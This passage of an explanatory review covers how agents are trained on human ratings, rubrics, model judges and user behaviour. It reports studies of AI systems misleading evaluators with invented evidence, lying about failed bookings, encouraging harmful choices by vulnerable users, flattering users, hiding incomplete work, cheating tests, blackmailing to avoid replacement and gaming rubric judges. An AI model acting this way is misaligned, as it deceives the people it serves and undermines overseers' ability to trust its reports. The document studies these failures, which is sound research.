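The limit $K$ matters because a model that stays close to its starting point can't strongly favour good answers. The limit $\log M$ matters because comparisons give information only about the answers people compared and similar ones. In the mathematical model behind the rule, answers have independent, normally distributed values, and the best of $m$ such values lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. So when data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The rule also implies that a developer should let the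 model's drift grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data she has.

To test the part about data, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. But a plain logarithm did almost exactly as well for that model, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger ones. The fit got slightly worse when the researchers randomly flipped a third of the labels.

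Again, no people took part, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model on the scores. The rule also assumes that the judges share no systematic error, and collecting more comparisons would not remove such an error.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the case these curves leave out, with real people as judges. Both of its tasks had known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

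The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Their evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

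People then judged outputs from before and after training, without being told which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after |
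|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than random guessing after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they weren't making less effort.

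Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

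When the researchers instead rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. So the problem seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result deserves more caution because it rests on ten evaluators and on a reward the researchers designed to imitate what people check. Someone with an hour might also have caught many of these errors, although real raters work under time limits too.

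Wen and colleagues tried to detect such errors from the model's internal activity. The method they used did little better than guessing on their own models, though it works almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Pleasing the users who are easiest to please

An agent usually has no information about which paid rater will judge a particular reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so an agent can flatter them more selectively.

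Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Most experiments used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, let it talk to more users and repeated the process.

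In one setting, the chatbot had to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked for support in doing something harmful, such as returning to drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

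Most real users would presumably not reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with a population in which only some users did. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The reward favours this behaviour because a chatbot that treated everyone alike would lose approval from one group or the other.

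Averages can hide such behaviour. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. The obvious remedies did not work reliably either. Drawing up to three-quarters of the training data from safety datasets improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, but the harmful advice largely persisted. When another model filtered out conversations it classified as harmful, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

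Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. The experiments show what a chatbot can learn if such users exist, but not how many there are or how real users would react over weeks of use.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Later evidence came from real users of ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

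In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests had looked good, and users who tried the update in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add tests for sycophancy.

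The comparison with users was not an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well when similar people test it. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Agents that oversell their work

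An agent that works alone for hours can hide more than a chatbot can, and its user sees less of what it did. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the account of overselling agents for Redwood Research, worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to handle several operations at once and allow them to be interrupted. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The agent also added no way to interrupt operations and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

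When Greenblatt asked the agent directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. He often saw agents leave out what a user would obviously want to know until someone asked, though they rarely told a direct lie. They also tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, particularly where nobody would immediately notice.

Greenblatt suspects the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader marks down an attempt that visibly fails or admits to a gap, but doesn't notice when a part is missing, the agent scores best by skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it. The briefing agent that stays silent about three unreadable files earns its extra marks in the same way. Greenblatt describes a collection of habits that add up to seeking the appearance of success, and he doesn't think the agents are carrying out a deliberate plan.

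This explanation fits the selection mechanism and Wen and colleagues' results, but it remains a guess because Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's training. Some of what he saw may have other causes. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This may reflect limits on length during training. Some failures may also come from a lack of ability. And he uses agents in an unusual way, running them for long periods without supervision on tasks near the limit of what they can do.

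Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports of more controlled evaluations, which used coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. These figures measure what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, so they don't show how often it misleads people in everyday work.

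Leike takes a more hopeful view of the same period. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he reports that Anthropic's models became much better behaved during 2025. His main evidence is automated auditing. One model puts the model being tested in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent only by harming people, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another model then judges the full record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November.

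Leike also reports that fairly simple measures were enough to stop models from taking harmful actions as agents, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced. His colleagues added some example data, some training tasks and some synthetic data for the reward model, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate of such actions fell to "essentially 0". However, a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the model ended up less aware of tests and better behaved.

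Opus 4.5 was the best-behaved model in Leike's audits, but it also left Greenblatt's program half converted. Both accounts can be right, because a model that never blackmails anyone may still hand in incomplete work. Audits put every model through comparable situations, so they can reveal a trend and show whether a remedy works, but only for the behaviour they measure. One person's experience can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but it can't establish how common the fault is or whether it is getting rarer.

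Audits can also suffer from the problem they are meant to detect. Leike calls his measure very imperfect and says Anthropic uses it to guide its alignment work. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's reports differ from his own experience partly because training fits models too closely to such measures. When he had separate AI reviewers check his agents' work, misleading reports sometimes fooled them, and runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had achieved more. A judge that reads the full record, as in Leike's audits, should be harder to fool than one that relies on the agent's report, although neither Leike nor Greenblatt tests this.

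Greenblatt and Leike disagree less about the future than about the present. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the faults he described would be much reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for future agents as his were for the agents of the time. He expected the faults to persist on work that experts disagree about and can't check quickly. Anthropic has made slow progress on such work, and Leike's best guess at the reason is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which the company has reliable answers. He also points out that the methods that worked in 2025 depend on people being able to read and understand what a model has done.

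## Can model judges and rubrics make scarce expert judgement go further?

When an expert marks one briefing, her mark applies only to that briefing. If she instead writes a rubric, a list of what a good briefing on these forty documents must do, a language model can act as a model judge and check every later attempt against it. She reads the documents once, and her afternoon's work can help to score thousands of attempts.

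### From a list to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed a version of this method at the data company Scale AI. It has five steps:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for one task and gives each a weight.
2. The agent makes several attempts at the task.
3. A model judge decides whether each attempt meets each criterion.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the attempt meets and divides by the total weight.
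5. Training uses the result as the attempt's reward.

With $k$ criteria, the reward for an attempt $y$ at task $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. A programmatic reward is the special case of one criterion that a program can check.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. The table applies these weights to three briefings. Briefing A reads smoothly but omits the clause in document 31. Briefing B explains the clause and why it will make the proposal fail, but it doesn't list the meeting's decisions and gets a minor fact about the last meeting wrong.

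| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the clause in document 31 | 1.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Gives the current budget total | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Lists the decisions the meeting must make | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Makes no claim the documents don't support | 0.9 | yes | no | yes |
| Reward | | 0.72 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

A beats B because it makes up for omitting the clause with points that are easier to earn. C meets all four criteria but is still a bad briefing. It quotes the clause on its second page, ninth in a list of fourteen contract terms, and lists every decision on the agenda, starting with the approval of the last meeting's minutes. Everything in it is true, but it leaves out the fact that the clause will make the proposal fail, so its reader will go into the meeting unaware of the problem.

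The developer could add a criterion requiring the briefing to explain what the clause means for the proposal. That would catch C, but only because somebody has seen C and worked out what was wrong with it.

### What rubrics add to a model judge

To test the method, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. One experiment used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. The researchers trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

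| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A model given a good answer to work from could therefore write a rubric about as useful for training as a physician's. Rubrics it wrote without a good answer led to scores about four points lower. Applying a single list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, to every question worked poorly.

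GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The rubric figures come from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which did better overall than adding up separate verdicts. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no model judge, the best rubric method beat plain marking by up to 7% in relative terms.

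A model that writes rubrics can also turn a bad question into bad criteria. One question in the science dataset asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence about boric acid. From this, a model produced seven criteria, including a heavily weighted one for explaining what immulcifiers do.

People who write criteria can test them for such faults. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts do this at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. An author writes a criterion, grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the model judge gives the same verdict. She then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem without alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration.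 The author had to specify that alliteration meant the repetition of stressed initial consonants.

Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tasks with such rubrics. The share of criteria it met on held-out tasks rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside tests of instruction-following rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. They also trained agents with expert rubrics in a simulated company, and report that scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. Surge AI has a commercial interest in these results, but it is harder to attribute the gains on outside tests to models exploiting its rubrics.

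Even light editing by people seems to change what a rubric rewards. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared model-written rubrics with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the revised version was generally stricter, which suggests that people mostly tightened criteria that were too easy to meet.

### Higher scores and worse answers

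In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, including some of Gunjal's original team, later examined how rubric training goes wrong. They took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

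Both judges made similar mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They often gave credit to answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic.

A better judge therefore solves part of the problem, but it can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after medical training that used the stronger judge. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

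The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the balance of the criteria, and they ran each training configuration only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to adding up rubric scores. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B with rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user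 wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A developer could run this test on any rubric with few resources.

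Their remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

Suppose the developer puts the clause and the budget total in one group, with a weight of 2.0, and the other two criteria in a second, with a weight of 1.6. Briefing B, which explains the clause, still scores 0.56, but now scores higher than A, which gets 0.44. C still scores 1.00, and would drop to 0.44 only if the first group had a rule that failed briefings for burying the problem. If the developer had instead grouped the clause with the list of decisions, B would have failed both groups and scored zero.

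With this method, coverage rose to 35.0 and appropriateness reached 36.8, which is 10.8 points higher than with the ordinary sum but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. The sum therefore causes part of the loss, but most of it remains, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for much of the rest. A language model scored both measures, but blind comparisons by two other judging set-ups, without any rubric, also favoured the untrained model in medicine.

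The simpler method of training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset, with no reinforcement learning, did surprisingly well in the same experiments. It gave about the same coverage as the grouped rubrics and left appropriateness *above* the untrained model's level, but scored lower on medical exam questions (59.5 against 65.1).

Rubric training does not fail everywhere. In writing tasks, judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small experiment on instruction-following, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of verdicts with a statistical model that estimates quality from their pattern, and reports a gain of 1.7 points over the usual method. The danger seems greatest when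 one decision matters far more than the rest, as in a medical emergency or the clause in document 31.

### A cheap judge and an expensive critic

Most of these rubrics stay fixed while the agent learns to exploit them. Christine Ye, of Stanford and an Anthropic research fellowship, and Joe Benton, of Anthropic, instead kept correcting the judge during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a weak model judge scores all the attempts, and an expert writes detailed criticism of a small number of them. The loop has four stages:

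1. Train the agent on the weak judge's scores.
2. Check a sample of its work with the expert, and stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. Collect fresh written criticism of the agent's latest work.
4. Use this criticism to improve the weak judge, then resume training.

The stopping point is the peak of the over-optimisation curve, which the developer can find only by asking the expert.

In the first of two tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and a copy of the same model served as the weak judge. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and planned the best first experiment that would take about a week. Haiku also judged the plans. The roughly 360 proposals came from two research training programmes.

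The "expert" was not a person in either task. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the research plans. This made it possible to find out what unlimited expert attention would achieve, because the researchers could also train each agent directly on the expert's own scores, using up to around 100,000 of them. The expert's marks out of 100 rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The results below give the *performance gap recovered*, the share of this improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

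$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score achieved} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with unlimited expert marking} - \text{score before training}}.$$

| Judge used in training | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, unaided | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge, prompted using expert criticism | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak judge, fine-tuned on expert criticism | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
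| The same, with more criticism | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The prompted judges received a rubric or a few examples of the expert's grading. To make a rubric, a strong model compared ten of the expert's critiques with the weak judge's and wrote instructions to bring the weak judge closer to the expert. Ye and Benton generated 20 such prompts for the stories and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. Rubrics helped with stories in the first round, but later revisions brought little improvement. For research plans, prompting did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Most of the expert's effort went into choosing between prompts and checking when to stop.

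Fine-tuning changes the judge's parameters so that it learns to write criticism like the expert's before giving a mark. Fine-tuning needed more of the expert's criticism at the start, because a small amount made the story judge agree with the expert less. The fine-tuned judges held up better during training, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals rather than waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

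Written criticism was much more useful than marks. A judge trained only to predict the expert's numbers, from as many samples as the heaviest fine-tuning run, began to mislead the agent within 200 training steps after every update. A judge that learned from the criticism without the numbers did as well as one that had both. A mark of 62 could reflect a weak ending, a cliché or a contradiction in the plot, and a judge that sees only the number cannot tell which. The criticism identifies the fault, so the judge has a better chance of recognising it in a different story. However, some of the advantage may come from the fact that the judge trained on criticism wrote out its reasoning before it gave a mark, while the judge trained only on numbers gave the mark directly.

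The fresh criticism also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted the story-writing agent from scratch with judges from different rounds, the judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one that had seen only the untrained agent's stories did not. Choosing the most informative stories for the expert to criticise did no better than choosing at random.

It is less clear how much human time this would save. The lightest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. If a critique of a briefing took an hour, the initial critiques and one update would take 4,500 hours, more than two years of one expert's work. Human experts would probably also disagree with each other, as GDPval's experts often did. Their marks would probably vary far more than Opus's, which changed by only four or five points when it marked the same story again.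 The study covered two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

### Learning from finished human work

Experts have already produced a great deal of work that nobody needs to grade. A developer can use it as an example of what good work looks like, and use a program to check the parts that have a definite answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two in a single reward. A second model, called a discriminator, learns to tell human work from the agent's. The agent's reward is

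$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes the check}] \times D,$$

where the first term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $D$ is the probability that a person produced the work, according to the discriminator. A fix that passes its tests and looks 40% likely to be human earns 0.4, and one that fails earns nothing however human it looks. Because the two parts multiply, a natural style can't make up for a wrong answer. The discriminator keeps training alongside the agent, so a habit that gives the agent away soon starts to cost it reward.

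Damani and colleagues used 22,000 human corrections to short Python programs. Ordinary training on test results taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, although its instructions told it not to. The combined reward raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, about the same as ordinary training, while keeping the changes as small as a person's. With the discriminator alone, the model made small changes but fixed no more bugs. In a number puzzle, ordinary training led the model to exploit a deliberately faulty checker. The combined reward raised its real success rate from 20% to 60% with very little cheating.

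In a third task, the model wrote stories, with popular Reddit stories as the human examples. No program can check whether a story is good, so another language model compared each one with a human story. The model's win rate, as measured by a different and stronger judge, rose from 2% to 22%. Its stories were also more varied than those from ordinary training. A check of this kind has all the weaknesses of a model judge, though the discriminator should make it harder for the model to exploit them with odd mannerisms.

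For the briefing, a developer could multiply the score from the simple checks on length, quotations and figures by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that an experienced analyst wrote the briefing. This would discourage a list of fourteen contract terms if analysts don't write that way. It would do little to discourage a well-written briefing that leaves out the clause, because that looks just like the work of an analyst who found nothing wrong in the files. Telling the two apart would require reading the forty documents and understanding why the clause matters.

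### Showing people where to look

All these methods reduce how often people must judge, but a model can also help people judge better. For example, it could read the forty documents and the briefing, then point out that the briefing omits a clause in document 31 that conflicts with the proposal. The reader would have struggled to find this omission herself, but she can confirm it in a few minutes by opening one file.

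OpenAI tested this idea before models were strong enough to do most of the reading. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the criticism found about 50% more faults. It also helped them find faults that other people had planted in misleading summaries, which more closely resemble the work of an agent that hides gaps in what it has done.

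In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's criticism to that of human reviewers 63% of the time. The models also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with a model reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught about as many real ones.

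Both studies measured whether people found more faults, not whether an agent trained on their verdicts does better work. Criticism can also distract a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of models reversed its usual preference when given a list of things to check, and a person might do the same when given a persuasive list of minor faults. A critic trained on human approval may also learn to write criticism that merely sounds right.

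### When the expert is wrong too

Expert criticism helps only if the expert can recognise good work, and Ye and Benton deliberately limit themselves to tasks where experts can. On hard-to-supervise tasks, a judge trained on experts' criticism would also learn to miss the flaws that the experts all miss.

Leike's team has made little progress on such tasks, but he doesn't think these tasks need to hold up the automation of alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that people need to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as they are, and don't have to work out how to control a superintelligence themselves. People can still read and understand its work because it is in their own field.

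He also points out that much of this research already has measurable goals, such as the performance gap recovered or the results of automated audits. For research without such goals, he suggests that people could write a rubric, train against it and keep revising it until it becomes hard to exploit. If an agent has poor taste in choosing research questions, it could try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. Choosing questions takes up only a small part of his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would still help a great deal.

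Some of the evidence on rubrics suggests that the second suggestion is harder to follow than it sounds. The medical models kept scoring higher as their answers got worse, and the researchers noticed only because they had another way to judge the answers. A measurable goal can also leave out the difficult part. When Haiku recovered 100% of the gap in research planning, it had learned to write plans that Opus 4.5 rated highly, but nobody ran the planned experiments to check whether they were good.

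Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval can't train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks, because approval on these tasks is not a reliable sign of being right. One alternative they consider is to train the agent on easier tasks and rely on what it learns to carry over. For instance, a developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then design good new ones. But to check that the skill carried over, she would have to judge the new tests, which she can't do reliably. She would need either a much better theory of how models generalise or a better way to judge the hard task.

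The other alternative is to break the hard task into parts that people can judge, an approach known as scalable oversight. In one version, called debate, two agents argue about an answer until the dispute comes down to a single point that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some parts will still call for judgement on which experts disagree, although the method helps if each part is easier than the whole. They also warn that the verdicts on the parts may be hard to combine, because they can all be wrong for the same reason.

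Suppose ten studies each find that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the problem if the assumption were false, the chance is at least 5%. Each study could still look sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be worse when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share their parameters and training data, and because people will have much more work to review. In most sciences, later results expose such errors, but here the first clear sign might come after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

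Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper, made a similar case in the comments on Leike's essay. He argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and correct one another, and that research by one model or a few closely related ones lacks this protection. He added that people can't isolate the doubtful judgements and check them separately, because an agent makes dozens of them even while writing code, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. He also expected the judgements to become less reliable as models surpass human abilities, since training would depend more on human preferences and less on examples of human work.

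Leike agreed that correlated errors are a real worry. He expects a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, and he thinks people could use that time to spot shared errors and prompt the systems to avoid them. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. He also said that a human-level automated researcher doesn't need to go far beyond human ability, and that developers can collect examples from human researchers doing the same work. The automated researcher would have to work out how to go much further. He conceded that improving performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points of the plan.

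Pfau replied that the systems may become *too* good, in ways that people can't follow. A model that does many papers' worth of research in a week could develop a sense of what is worth pursuing that it can't explain, as experienced scientists do. People would then have to let the model steer the research by that sense or give up much of the speed that made automation attractive. Leike's answer on correlated errors depends on people continuing to understand the important results, and Pfau doubts they can do that without slowing the work down.

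## Can what users do replace asking them for ratings?

An expert's time is expensive, but users react to an agent's work all day without being paid. The person with the briefing might copy a paragraph into an email, rewrite the second page, type "You never mention the lease", or close the window. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction that a developer infers from such behaviour without asking anyone. Developers like it because few users answer when asked. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users who give explicit feedback at 1–3% and notes that they often hold extreme opinions.

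### One action, several meanings

Most of these actions have an obvious reading and at least one other:

| What the user does | Obvious reading | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer was good or bad | She was reacting to the tone |
| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | Her first request was unclear |
| Corrects the agent | The answer contains a mistake | She is mistaken, or is adding a new requirement |
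| Keeps an edit | The edit is good | She hasn't checked it |
| Reverts an edit | The edit is bad | Her plans changed |
| Leaves | She has what she needs | She gave up |
| Moves the mouse over a passage | The passage interests her | She is scrolling |

A developer can rule out some of these explanations by looking at several signals together. A user who leaves after copying the briefing probably got what she wanted, but if she leaves after rephrasing her request three times, she probably didn't. An edit that survives for a month is also better evidence than one that survives for an hour, because it has had more chances to cause trouble. But people also keep bad work, such as the merged fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* that didn't make programs any faster. And if the briefing omits the clause in document 31, a reader who doesn't know it's missing may still copy the briefing, keep it and thank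 the agent.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mouse movements and gaze help predict which chatbot reply a person prefers. Workers on Mechanical Turk asked chatbots about topics of their choice while a website recorded their mouse position and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The dataset covers 59 workers and includes 695 tasks in which they chose between two replies. Reward models that had only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A simple classifier that also used the recordings was right 64% of the time.

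Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, partly because readers have to move the mouse into the text box to scroll through a long reply, so its movements partly reflect how far they read. By the formula used earlier for human judges, a prediction that is right 64% of the time carries about 0.06 bits of information about the user's choice. That is eight times as much as one that is right 55% of the time, but a developer would still need a great many such predictions. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task, so people who skim a reply at work may produce less informative data.

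### Who responds

Even a signal with only one meaning can mislead if some people are more likely to send it than others. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a briefing and 900 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the developer receives nine approvals and four complaints. Approval appears to be 69%, although 90% of users are satisfied. With more sessions at the same click rates, the estimate would vary less but stay near 69%.

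The distortion is easiest to calculate with odds. If $s$ is the share of satisfied users, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

$$\text{observed odds of approval} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}.$$

If 90% of users are satisfied, the odds of satisfaction are 9 to 1. If satisfied users are a quarter as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, the odds among respondents fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69% satisfied.

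This distortion can differ between two versions of an agent, because an agent's behaviour can change who responds. Comparing their approval rates can therefore mislead a developer. Suppose a second version satisfies only 800 of 1,000 users but apologises so well that dissatisfied users respond no more often than satisfied ones. If 1% of each group responds, it receives eight approvals and two complaints. Its measured approval is 80%, against 69% for the better version. Training on these clicks would reward the agent for discouraging complaints.

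If the developer knew the response rates, she could correct the figures by counting each approval as 100 users and each complaint as 25. That would give 900 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied ones. But to learn the rates, she would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who never click anything, and persuade most of them to answer.

### ImplicitRM: what not copying may mean

Copying is harder to correct for than clicking, because no action clearly marks an answer as bad. A reader who doesn't copy a paragraph may dislike it or may have no use for a copy. People also copy some kinds of answer more than others. They often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a good reply in a casual conversation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called ImplicitRM.

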